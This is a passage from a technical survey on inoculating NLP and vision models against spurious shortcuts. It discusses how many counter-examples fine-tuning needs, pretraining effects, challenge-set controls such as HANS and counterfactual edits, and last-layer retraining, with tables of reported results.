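With 100 examples, the model's score on the counter-examples rises by 28 points, but only because it answers "no" more often. It can't distinguish the two kinds any better than before. Someone who fine-tuned on only 100 examples would probably also see the original score fall and record Outcome 3, even though 10,000 examples would have given something close to Outcome 1.

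Min and colleagues tested BERT on the lexical overlap pairs in HANS, where every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. Without counter-examples in its training data, BERT answered "entailment" 24 points more often when the first sentence entailed the second than when it didn't. Adding their largest set of inversions, which swap a sentence's subject and object, raised that difference to 50 points.

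A curve can also rise late because the early samples didn't cover every part of the task. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) compares this to collecting coupons. If a task has n separate parts and each random example covers one of them, it takes about n × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) examples on average to cover them all. For the thirty templates in HANS, that is about 120. A random sample of 100 would miss one template on average, which matters if the model doesn't transfer what it learned from the others.

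Both problems are reasons to fine-tune on several different numbers of counter-examples, such as 30, 100, 300 and 1,000, and to plot the scores on each kind of example separately.

### Predicting the dose for pretrained models

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested whether description length predicts how many counter-examples a model needs. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, T5 and a recurrent network with pretrained word vectors to judge whether sentences are grammatical.

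The target features came from three areas of English grammar, and the spurious features included sentence length, tense and particular words. In one pair, the target feature is that the verb agrees with its subject, and the spurious feature is that the noun just before the verb is singular. The sentence "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features, and changing "wound" to "wounds" leaves only the spurious one.

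For each of the 20 pairs, Lovering and colleagues started with 2,000 examples that had both features or neither, then introduced examples with only the spurious feature (s-only) at shares of 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. They recorded the lowest share at which the model's F-score, which combines precision and recall, exceeded 0.99.

They then compared this dose with relative extractability, which is the description length of the spurious feature divided by that of the target feature. A higher ratio means that the target feature is easier to extract relative to the spurious one. If the easy feature in the 100-label example were spurious and the hard one were the target, the ratio would be 15.4 / 49.1, or about 0.31.

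The models needed fewer counter-examples as the ratio rose. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5, −0.58 for the recurrent network and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target feature was easier to extract than the spurious one, the models tended to learn the right rule without any counter-examples. T5 generally needed more counter-examples than the others, perhaps because the researchers added a classification layer instead of having it produce text as in pretraining.

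Much of the predictive power came from the spurious feature. Its description length alone correlated with the dose at −0.71 for BERT and −0.73 for RoBERTa, compared with 0.44 and 0.14 for the target feature's description length alone. The difference could be because the 20 pairs share only three kinds of target. Still, it suggests that a model may need many counter-examples because the spurious feature is very easy, even if the target feature isn't especially hard.

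These correlations call for caution for two reasons. First, Lovering and colleagues' language tests had no sentences with only the target feature, so a model could pass the 0.99 threshold with the rule "yes if both features are present". Second, they measured the target feature's extractability by training a classifier to separate examples with both features from examples with only the spurious one. The fine-tuned model has to learn nearly the same distinction, so we should expect some correlation.

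Description length is also not a fixed property of a feature. Lovering and colleagues repeated the number-sequence task with a very similar network and got about 398,000 bits for "first number equals the last" and 242,000 for neighbouring repeats, reversing the 2020 order. The first figure is nearly twice the 200,000 bits needed to send the labels without a classifier. They explain that classifiers trained on the small early blocks overfitted, and when a classifier confidently predicts the wrong label, the correct one takes more than one bit to encode.

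### Whether extractability is the cause

Lovering and colleagues say they did not establish a causal link between how easy a feature is to extract and how many counter-examples a model needs. Features that are easy to extract may differ from others in ways that also affect that number.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) provides some causal evidence that a feature's prominence affects how much a network relies on it. The study used artificial data with two features and multiplied one feature's contribution to the input, without changing how often that feature predicted the label correctly. Networks relied on the amplified feature more than an ideal classifier would, even when it was the less reliable one. This happened, for example, with 64-fold amplification of a feature that was correct 85% of the time when the other was correct 90% of the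 time. Linear models showed little of this bias.

Hermann and colleagues found the same effect in images of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the class. An image classifier relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when that colour was less reliable. So making a feature easier to extract can cause a network to depend on it. They didn't measure how many counter-examples would reverse the effect.

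Donoway and colleagues instead made the target skill easier for language models by teaching them a related skill, multiplication written with operators, before fine-tuning them on the target task. The models then needed roughly 10 to 100 times less information from the new training data. This experiment is closer to what inoculation requires, but the task had no competing heuristic.

### How pretraining changes the dose

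A pretrained model may be able to extract a feature and still not rely on it. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) separated the two by pretraining twelve RoBERTa models on 1 million to 1 billion words and comparing them with the standard RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion.

Each of their 20 tasks paired a linguistic feature, such as the main verb ending in "-ing", with a surface feature, such as the sentence containing "the". The two features always agreed in the ordinary training data. The researchers then replaced 10, 30 or 100 of the roughly 10,000 training sentences (0.1%, 0.3% or 1%) with counter-examples. They used both spurious-only and target-only sentences, which are easy to generate when the surface feature is unrelated to the linguistic one. The test sentences came from different templates.

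The table shows the dose at which the linguistic rule began to overtake the surface rule across the tasks.

| Words of pretraining | Dose at the change |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Change still incomplete at 1% |
| 10 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already under way at 0% |

In control experiments, where only one feature predicted the label, most models learned either kind of feature. The exceptions were models pretrained on less than 100 million words, which did poorly on two of the four linguistic features. So most of the additional pretraining affected which feature the models preferred, after they could already represent both. This resembles the Missed Connection Hypothesis, under which BERT has the grammatical information but doesn't use it.

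The surface feature also mattered a lot. Most models learned the linguistic rule without counter-examples when the surface feature was sentence length, but strongly favoured the surface rule when it was title case. In the task that paired title case with irregular past-tense verbs, RoBERTa-base needed 10 counter-examples, the models trained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100, and those trained on 1 million words never learned the linguistic rule.

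But these features are simple. Warstadt and colleagues note that inference depends on grammar, meaning and knowledge of the world together, and suggest that a preference for features that combine them takes more data to learn. RoBERTa-base often prefers linguistic features in these tasks, but after training on MNLI it still relies on the heuristics that HANS tests for.

### Why a few hundred examples can be enough

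Jha and colleagues' results seem to conflict with the HANS experiments, in which BERT improved greatly after Min and colleagues added 405 pairs, about 0.1% of the training data. Most likely, BERT had already learned much of the relevant grammar in pretraining, whereas the small network had to learn what a repeated number is from the task itself.

Pretraining isn't essential if the target feature is easy. In Lovering and colleagues' version of the number task, when the target feature was "contains the number 1", the small network made no errors once 0.1% of the examples (200 sequences) were spurious-only. When the target feature was "first number equals the last", it still failed with a large part of the data spurious-only. Both networks started from random weights, so the difference must come from the features.

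Donoway and colleagues describe this as the difference between eliciting an ability and teaching one. If a model has eight equally plausible rules for a task, and only one of them gives the correct label for a certain example, that example is enough to identify the rule. If the right rule isn't among the eight, the model has to build it, which takes much more data. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that a small change to the model can be enough for elicitation. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap.

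The experiments also use different measures of success. Jha and colleagues measured accuracy on target-only examples, which HANS doesn't contain. BERT could do very well on HANS and still wrongly reject entailed pairs with little overlap. Some of the apparent conflict may therefore come from Jha and colleagues using a harder test.

The number of counter-examples a model needs to recover helps diagnose its failure. Recovery after a few dozen varied counter-examples suggests that the model already had the target feature but the original data hadn't trained it to use it. If recovery takes 50,000, the original data still had a gap, but the model probably also had to learn the feature, and a model with better pretraining might have needed far fewer.

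### Number or share

Jha and colleagues always started from 200,000 examples, so they couldn't tell whether the turning point depends on the number of counter-examples (2,000) or their share of the data (1%). In a much larger or smaller dataset, 1% would be a very different number of counter-examples from 2,000.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory that bears on this. They treat training as a search for the rule with the lowest total cost, L + N × D. L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits per example that the rule's errors cost. A heuristic has a low L and a higher D, so it wins when there is little data. The target rule becomes cheaper when

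N > (L_target − L_heuristic) / (D_heuristic − D_target)

In experiments on images of handwritten digits in which colour was a shortcut, the predicted and observed dataset sizes at which networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976 across different settings. But the networks switched more gradually than the theory predicts, and the experiments varied the total amount of data, not the number of added counter-examples.

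The formula can still give a rough estimate. Suppose the target rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the heuristic and makes no errors. If the heuristic is wrong on 1% of the examples, encoding its errors takes about 0.081 bits per example, so the change to the target rule comes at about 12,400 examples, of which 124 are counter-examples. If it is wrong on only 0.1%, encoding its errors takes about 0.0114 bits per example, and the change comes at about 87,700 examples, of which 88 are counter-examples. Making the share of counter-examples ten times smaller therefore reduces the number needed by less than a third.

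On this account, the number of counter-examples matters much more than their share of the training data. But this assumes that training continues until the model finds the simplest rule. With only three epochs of fine-tuning, a small share could still delay the change. That delay is less of a concern when researchers fine-tune on the challenge examples alone.

The theory may also explain why pretraining reduces the number of counter-examples needed. If a model has already learned most of what the target rule requires, describing that rule takes fewer additional bits, so the model can learn it from less data. Marty and colleagues propose this explanation but didn't test it, because they trained their own networks from random weights.

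## Checking that the model learned the rule and not the added dataset

A model can close the gap on a challenge set by learning patterns that come from how researchers built the set. The added examples and the challenge test usually come from the same program, so they share sentence patterns, vocabulary and any accidental cue to the label. ESIM's quick recovery on the numerical set, for instance, could have come from learning three rules that ignore the numbers. One safeguard is to withhold some constructions from training, as in the HANS experiments. *Diversify Your Datasets* (Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues, 2019) generalizes this by changing one property of the examples between training and test, keeping the others fixed, and checking whether the gain remains.

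### Two failures that fine-tuning seemed to fix

Rozen and colleagues tested two kinds of inference in a BERT model trained on MNLI. The first was dative alternation, the choice between "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". The second was numerical comparison, in which having 3 apples entails having more than 2.

Rozen and colleagues turned MNLI premises into templates with at least four slots and asked crowdworkers for six ways to fill each slot. This gave 91,000 dative pairs from 28 templates and 602,000 number pairs from 30. In one dative example, the premise says that some allies promise to lend Italy some land. This entails that they promised to lend some land to Italy, and also that they promised to lend some land. Another hypothesis says that they promised to lend Italy, which the researchers labelled a contradiction. The number pairs used values from 2 to 999, with "more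 than", "less than" or nothing before them.

The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent before any added training.

| Test | All | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.66 | 83.56 | 84.12 | 86.37 |
| Dative alternation | 50.78 | 99.92 | none in the set | 2.25 |
| Numerical reasoning | 39.77 | 50.25 | 1.69 | 55.31 |

On the datives, BERT answered "entailment" almost every time, as the lexical overlap heuristic would.

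Rozen and colleagues then ran the ordinary inoculation test, in which no template appeared in both the training and test sets. With up to 4,000 dative examples, accuracy on the contradictions rose from almost nothing to 90%, and the MNLI score fell by about 2 points. The numerical pairs took about 10,000 examples, and the MNLI score fell by up to 6.5 points. Rozen and colleagues used Liu and colleagues' criteria and interpreted both results as gaps in MNLI, although the 6.5-point drop puts the numerical result close to Outcome 3.

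### Changing one property at a time

For the next step, they sorted the templates by sentence length and by the depth of the verb or number in the parse tree. Simple sentences have fewer than 16 words, and complex ones have more than 25.

BERT did well on simple dative sentences, whatever the complexity of its training sentences. It did worse on complex sentences after training on simple ones than after training on complex ones. Changing the main verb between training and test made little difference. A training set for datives therefore seems to need varied sentence structures more than varied verbs.

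This split can't detect one problem with the dative set. Judging by the published examples, the hypothesis alone is enough to predict the label. A sentence that ends with "lend Italy" is a contradiction, and one that mentions the land is entailed. BERT could have learned to spot the missing object without comparing the two sentences. Training a classifier on only the hypotheses would check for this, but Rozen and colleagues don't report one.

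In the tests with numbers, the range of the numbers mattered far more than sentence structure. After 3,000 examples, results on more complex and simpler sentences differed by at most 3.2 points. To test the effect of range, Rozen and colleagues trained BERT on numbers from 30 to 49, then tested it on the same templates with different words in the slots. It did much better on 30 to 49 than on 60 to 79 or 200 to 299, where its accuracy was still below 70% after 20,000 examples and seemed to have levelled off. The curve for numbers from 1000 to 9999 was much the same as for 200 to 299.

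They suggest that BERT mostly memorised which number was larger in particular pairs. They first took the ordinary test result as a sign of a gap in the training data, but after the controlled split they concluded that the model has an inherent weakness.

### How far the number result supports a model limitation

Memorising is possible within the narrow range. The 20 numbers from 30 to 49 make 400 ordered pairs. With three options for the phrase before each number, that gives 3,600 combinations, so 20,000 examples cover each one five or six times on average.

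Memorisation explains the earlier experiment less well. The numbers from 2 to 999 make almost a million ordered pairs, and 100,000 training examples can cover at most about a tenth of them. Yet after training on them, BERT was almost perfectly accurate on templates it hadn't seen in training. If the examples were spread fairly evenly over the range, BERT can't have memorised most of the test pairs. It may instead have learned roughly how large each number is, since each would appear about 200 times. That would let it compare new pairs of familiar numbers, but not numbers missing from the added data.

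If so, the limitation is real but narrow. BERT didn't extend the comparison to a new range of numbers, but training data that covers a wide range would still fix the failure within that range. Whether to call this a data gap or a model limitation depends on whether the intended rule has to apply to numbers that the added examples don't cover.

The learning rate is another reason for caution. Rozen and colleagues fine-tuned at 0.0000007, while Huang and colleagues used 0.00001 to 0.00003 for RoBERTa, which has a similar architecture. Liu and colleagues try several rates before attributing a failure to the model. At a higher rate, the model might have needed fewer than 10,000 counter-examples, and perhaps reached a higher plateau.

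### Numbers in newer models

Newer models are less sensitive to the range of the numbers. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) puts numbers from wider and wider ranges into mathematics problems and counts logical errors separately from arithmetic errors. From the original problems to those with the widest range, the rate of logical errors rose from 29% to 43.3% for Mistral 7B but only from 4% to 5.3% for GPT-4o, and it fell from 5% to 4% for o3-mini.

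Language models still use shortcuts to compare quantities. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked Qwen3 and Olmo-3 models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. Accuracy dropped sharply when the two quantities were close. When one Qwen3 model compared metric lengths that were close, two crude cues (which numeral is larger and which unit is larger) explained 76% of the variation in how strongly it preferred one answer. The true difference in length explained 2%, partly because it varies so little among close pairs.

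*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports that models were only slightly better than chance at comparing numbers written in different notations, even though simple classifiers could recover the numbers' sizes from the models' internal representations. This resembles the Missed Connection Hypothesis about BERT's grammar.

These studies don't fine-tune a model on one range and test it on another, so they can't confirm or overturn the 2019 result. Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) come closer in *Nothing from Something*. They trained a GPT-2-sized model on 10,000 single-digit additions and subtractions, leaving out every problem with zero as a term or as the whole answer. The model failed on problems with zero, but improved substantially after tens or hundreds of examples. Pretraining on text without numerals or mathematical symbols roughly halved the number of examples it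 needed. When they held out a different digit, the model didn't have this trouble. So a network can sometimes handle a number it hasn't practised with, and a failure on one number can come from a gap in the training data, though a single new digit is a much smaller step than a new range.

Fine-tuning itself may also contribute to a model's failure to transfer the rule. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) finds that pretrained models can generalise more flexibly from information in the prompt than from fine-tuning on the same information. If a model doesn't transfer the rule after inoculation, it may be worth testing it again with the counter-examples in its prompt.

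### A train-by-test grid

Rozen and colleagues trained on only one range in their number-range experiment. A fuller version would train a separate model on each range and test every model on all the ranges. The grid below uses number ranges, but the same layout works for sentence templates, vocabulary or text source.

| Added training examples | Test on 30–49 | Test on 200–299 | Test on 1000–9999 | Original test |
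|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Starting score | Starting score | Starting score | Starting score |
| Control sentences | Effect of extra training | Effect of extra training | Effect of extra training | Loss |
| 30–49 | Same range | Transfer | Transfer | Loss |
| 200–299 | Transfer | Same range | Transfer | Loss |
| Half from each range | Same range | Same range | Transfer | Loss |

Each row starts from the same failed model and adds the same number of examples, with the labels balanced within each range. Apart from the control sentences, the training sets should differ only in the numbers. It helps to record accuracy for each label separately and to repeat every row with several random seeds.

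The useful comparisons are between models in the same column. Suppose the model trained on 30–49 scores 65% on the 200–299 test. If the model trained on 200–299 scores 95% on that test, the first model learned something specific to its own range. If both score about 65%, the higher range may be harder, or beyond the model's ability. The bottom row shows whether more varied training data helps. If training on both lower ranges clearly improves the score on 1000–9999, but training on either one alone doesn't, that would suggest the earlier training data was too narrow.

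It's best to change one property per grid, because if a model fails on new words in new templates, either could be the cause. The split can also be stricter than one that only changes words or numbers. Mackintosh and colleagues kept every verb in the test set for a construction out of that construction's training set. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) holds out whole patterns of evidence, such as a player who keeps winning but loses one match, so that a model can't succeed by memorising a scenario.

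### Counterfactually edited examples

*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) provides a filled-in grid for counterfactually edited data, in which people change an example just enough to change its label. Crowdworkers edited film reviews and SNLI pairs this way. For SNLI, some rewrote the premise and others the hypothesis. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent.

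| Trained on | Original pairs | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original pairs | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 3,300 with edited premises | 50.6 | 66.3 | 50.1 |
| 3,300 with edited hypotheses | 71.9 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| All of the above (8,300) | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 8,300 original pairs | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 500,000 original pairs | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

Training on edited premises raised the score on edited premises by 27 points and lowered the other two scores. The control, BERT trained on the 8,300 original pairs, scored 66.1% on edited hypotheses. That is almost as high as after training on edited hypotheses, so much of the gain from that training didn't require edits. On edited premises, the control scored only 44.6%, and even training on half a million original pairs didn't match training on the 3,300 edited ones.

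The likely reason is that a model can predict the label of many SNLI pairs from the hypothesis alone. Kaushik and colleagues trained a network on the hypotheses of the full dataset, without the premises. It scored 69.0% on the original test and 15.4% on the pairs with edited premises. This shortcut fails on the edited pairs because the label changes while the hypothesis stays the same. When they trained the same kind of network on the 8,300 mixed pairs, it scored 44.0% on the original test, compared with 60.2% after training on 8,300 original pairs.

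"Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data" also tested whether a model could tell edited text from original text, because it could then apply a separate rule to each. BERT classified 77.3% of film reviews correctly, when guessing would give 50%. On two sets of SNLI pairs it scored 64.8% and 69.7%, when always giving the more common answer would score 66.7%. It is therefore more plausible that a model learned a separate rule for edited reviews than for edited SNLI pairs. This check is easy to run, and it would suit template sentences even better.

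Even so, training on the edited reviews improved BERT's scores on text from other sources. Trained on a mix of 3,400 original and edited reviews, BERT scored 85.1% on Amazon reviews, 82.9% on Twitter posts and 89.4% on Yelp reviews. Trained on 3,400 original reviews alone, it scored 80.0%, 79.3% and 85.3%.

For natural language inference, this benefit mostly disappeared. Huang and colleagues' RoBERTa did no better on MNLI when trained on the mixed pairs than on the same number of ordinary pairs, and it did worse on the negation stress test than when trained on the 1,700 unedited pairs alone. They suggest lower variety as a possible cause, since the mixed set has about 42,500 different four-word sequences and the ordinary set has 60,200. Joshi and He found that a better-pretrained model gains less. On MNLI, BERT scored 60.2% with edited data and 59.7% without, while RoBERTa scored 70.0% with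 it and 73.8% without. Accuracy on the non-entailment half of HANS never exceeded 10%, with or without edited data, so training on the edits did not stop models from relying on the lexical overlap heuristic.

Joshi and He also made a grid by type of edit, using 1,400 training examples in every row. These are RoBERTa's scores in per cent.

| Trained on | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Quantity changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
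|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

A model trained only on replaced words gained 4.5 points when tested on replaced words but got worse on all five other kinds of edit, which a test on replaced words alone would have missed. Some of those losses are within the variation between runs. In Joshi and He's linear model, where the target features and the heuristic have equally strong signals, editing only some of the target features does more harm than editing none if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the target signal.

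Training on one kind of edit can also improve accuracy on others. In a yes-or-no reading task, swapping part of the training data for 683 examples involving word replacements raised accuracy on every kind of edit, including from 61.0% to 70.8% on changed quantities. Looser edits may also help. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) reports better results in sentiment classification from freer rewrites than from minimal edits, as long as the rewrites stay fairly close to the original text.

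### Choosing which challenge examples to add

The choice of examples within a challenge set can matter too. Chen and Tanrikulu compared three ways of choosing examples from Adversarial SQuAD. The first was the random sample described earlier. The second used only passages with a misleading sentence, since the set also includes ordinary passages. For the third, cartographic inoculation, they trained the model on the challenge set for five epochs, recorded its F1 score on each example after every epoch, and chose the examples whose scores varied most, which they call ambiguous. The table gives F1 scores.

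| Added examples | SQuAD | Adversarial SQuAD | Sentences shuffled | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 71.0 | 69.1 | 49.8 |
| 700 random | 84.2 | 81.3 | 73.9 | 48.0 |
| 700 with a misleading sentence | 83.3 | 82.1 | 75.7 | 45.4 |
| 500 most ambiguous | 83.6 | 83.4 | 76.0 | 46.9 |

The ambiguous examples close 81% of the gap on Adversarial SQuAD and 40% on the shuffled version, compared with 67% and 28% for the random ones. Chen and Tanrikulu conclude that their method gives larger gains with less damage elsewhere. But in their results, scores on SQuAD and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions from other sources, are slightly lower with the ambiguous examples than with the random ones.

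The gains are also hard to trust because the test may have included the examples added to training. The challenge set has 1,787 examples, of which 728 have a misleading sentence, so training on 700 of those leaves only 28 unseen ones for testing. The 500 ambiguous examples make up 28% of the set, and the model was unreliable on them, so keeping them in the test would inflate the score more than keeping random ones. Shuffling the sentences doesn't help, because the questions and answers stay the same. TriviaQA is the only challenging test here without this possible overlap, and all three inoculated models do worse on it than the original model.

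### Better outside scores with the same shortcut

A test from another source can mislead as well, because it may contain the same shortcut. In *Think Twice*, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) measured how much question-answering models rely on such shortcuts. For each suspected shortcut, they computed a related feature, such as the distance between the answer and the nearest word from the question. They then split the test set into examples with low and high values and compared the model's accuracy on the two groups.

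To allow for chance, they drew 100 samples of 800 examples from each group. Their measure of reliance is the low end of the model's scores on the easier group minus the high end of its scores on the harder group, or zero if the two ranges overlap. A model can reduce this difference just by getting worse on the easier group, so the score on the harder group is also needed. Human scores are needed too, because some examples are harder for everyone. Human annotators also did worse on questions with long answers, for instance, so a difference there needn't come from a heuristic.

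Mikula and colleagues applied this to BERT trained on SQuAD, before and after using several methods to reduce reliance on a shortcut. One method makes the model less confident on examples where the shortcut works. When they used it against the distance heuristic, the F1 score on Natural Questions, another question-answering dataset, rose from 67.8 to 75.3, and the average over three outside datasets rose by 2.8 points. Reliance on the heuristic rose by 1.1 points, which is small enough to be noise, but the better outside scores clearly didn't come from giving up the shortcut.

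They then trained RoBERTa-large on other datasets and measured the same seven heuristics. The model also learned each of its SQuAD heuristics from at least one other dataset. After training on TriviaQA, it relied on all seven more than after training on SQuAD. This complicates the TriviaQA result above, since a model might lose points on TriviaQA because it gave up a SQuAD shortcut. Of the outside datasets, only AdversarialQA, which contains questions written to fool a model, reduced reliance on every heuristic for which the model's reliance had exceeded the human level.

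Using several outside tests is safer than using one, but they don't always agree. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 language models on up to 128 inference examples and tested them on seven other datasets. After training on SNLI, the largest OPT model scored 86.0% on MNLI, 58.8% on HANS and 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing would give 50%. The largest OLMo2 model scored 84.1%, 66.7% and 69.6% on the same tests. They also compared scores during training, after removing the part predictable from the original test score. For some models, the adjusted scores on two outside tests rose and fell together, while for others one rose as the other fell.

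Boglioni and colleagues checked whether these test sets were in the models' pretraining data, but the results were mostly inconclusive. For recent models, using a newly written transfer test avoids this uncertainty.

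## Retraining only the last layer

A model that recovers after inoculation may have had the target feature all along, or it may have learned it from the added examples. Ordinary fine-tuning can't distinguish these cases, because it can change every weight in the network. A stricter test is to freeze every layer except the last, so the added examples can only change how much each existing feature contributes to the output.

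*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) proposed retraining only the last layer to repair models that rely on shortcuts, and called the method deep feature reweighting. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) then used it to measure what different training methods put into a model's representation.

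### The procedure

All the layers except the last turn an input x into a list of numbers, e(x). The image model in most of these experiments produces 2,048 of them. The last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each label. The test has five steps:

1. Train the whole network on the original data in the usual way.
2. Collect a small balanced set that the network hasn't trained on. For each label, it has as many examples that break the heuristic as examples that follow it.
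3. Discard the last layer, freeze the rest, and compute e(x) for every example in the balanced set.
4. Fit a new last layer to these numbers.
5. Measure accuracy on separate test examples.

With two labels, written y = +1 and y = −1, step 4 is a logistic regression. It finds the weights w and the constant b that minimise

(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·e(xᵢ) + b))) + λ Σ |wⱼ|

The first term is small when the scores have the right sign and are far from zero. The second penalizes large weights, which sets many weights to exactly zero. This penalty matters because there can be far fewer examples than weights. On one dataset with about 500 examples, Kirichenko and colleagues got 92.9% with the penalty and 87.7% without it. They also repeat the fit ten times on different balanced samples and average the weights.

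### Worst-group accuracy

These papers divide the data into groups, one for each combination of label and shortcut. In the bird pictures described earlier, known as Waterbirds, the shortcut is the background. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, report the accuracy of each group in per cent:

| Group | Training images | Before | After retraining the last layer |
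|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 99.6 | 95.6 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 86.5 | 91.3 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 72.9 | 92.6 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 96.5 | 95.1 |

Worst-group accuracy, the lowest figure in each column, rises from 72.9% to 91.3%, and the worst group changes from waterbirds on land to landbirds on water. An average weighted by the training mix would hide most of the problem, because 95% of the training images are in the two groups where the background matches the bird.

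### Results on four datasets

Kirichenko and colleagues tested two image datasets and two text datasets. In CelebA, the label is whether a person is blond and the shortcut is gender. In MNLI, the shortcut is a negation word in the hypothesis, such as "never", which is correlated with the contradiction label. HANS does not test this heuristic. In CivilComments, the label is whether an online comment is toxic and the shortcut is a mention of a demographic group, such as women or Muslims. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the mean weighted by how common each group is in the training data.

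| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Mean, before | Mean, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

If we treat the mean as the original score and the worst group's score as the challenge score, the new last layer closes 78% of the gap on Waterbirds and 86% on CelebA, but only 52% on MNLI and 40% on CivilComments. The means fall by up to 5 points. We expect some loss, because the shortcut helps on a test with the original mix of groups.

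The network had learned features of the target even when its training data contained no counter-examples. When Kirichenko and colleagues removed both small groups from the Waterbirds training data, worst-group accuracy was 31.9%. Retraining the last layer on a balanced set from the original training data raised it to 89.9%, although that data has only 56 waterbirds on land. They also coloured handwritten digits so that colour predicted the label perfectly. The network scored 0% on its worst group, and 77.3% after they retrained the last layer. A network trained without the colour shortcut scored 94.5%, so some of the target feature was missing from the first network or hard for the last layer to use.

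Izmailov and colleagues compared ordinary training with group DRO, which trains the whole network to reduce the loss on whichever group is doing worst. The smallest group in the validation data limits the size of each balanced set. The results are worst-group accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset | Balanced set | Ordinary, before | Ordinary, after | Group DRO, before | Group DRO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
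| Waterbirds | 4 × 133 = 532 | 68.9 | 91.1 | 90.7 | 89.9 |
| CelebA | 4 × 182 = 728 | 44.0 | 89.4 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| MNLI | 6 × 613 = 3,678 | 67.5 | 72.6 | 73.5 | 73.3 |
| CivilComments | 4 × 2,111 = 8,444 | 61.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 | 77.3 |

(The CivilComments scores are higher than in the previous table partly because Izmailov and colleagues used four broad groups, where the earlier paper used sixteen overlapping ones.)

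Group DRO is far ahead before the last layer is retrained, but afterwards the two methods are within two points of each other on every dataset. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that group DRO mostly learns a better last layer rather than better features. The same could be true of inoculation. A model that recovers when all its weights are fine-tuned may have needed only a new last layer.

### What success and failure imply

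If the new last layer works, the frozen representation already contained the target feature, or something that does the same job on the test. The model had given it too little weight because the original data didn't require more. This data gap resembles the Missed Connection Hypothesis. The heuristic's feature may still be there after retraining succeeds. *BiasFlow* (2026) makes this point about worst-group accuracy in general, warning that a high score doesn't prove that the layers below the last one ignore the shortcut.

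Running the test on the pretrained model, before it has trained on the original data, can also show where the feature came from. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues got 88.7% from a network trained only on ImageNet, a general image collection, so most of the success there comes from pretraining. On MNLI, training on the dataset itself mattered more. Izmailov and colleagues got 37.4% from pretrained BERT, close to the 33% expected from guessing, and 73.8% after training on MNLI. So the dataset that taught BERT the negation shortcut also taught it much of what it needed to avoid the shortcut, or at least put that information into a form the last layer can read.

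Failure is harder to interpret because the feature may be absent or may be present in a form that a linear layer can't use. Without pretraining, the Waterbirds network scored 6.9%, and a new last layer raised this only to 53.9%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Kirichenko and colleagues think 4,800 images are too few to learn useful features from scratch. On CelebA, which has more than 160,000 training images, the same procedure without pretraining reached 85.0%. The Waterbirds failure therefore also seems to come from the training data, but from a shortage of images that reweighting can't fix.

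If ordinary inoculation fixes the failure and last-layer retraining doesn't, the added examples must have changed the representation. The model may have learned the feature from them, or training on them may have only rearranged information that was already there.

### When the feature is out of the last layer's reach

Last-layer retraining works best when the target feature and the shortcut occupy different parts of the representation. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) finds this kind of separation in experiments with small two-layer networks. The features are less cleanly separated in larger networks.

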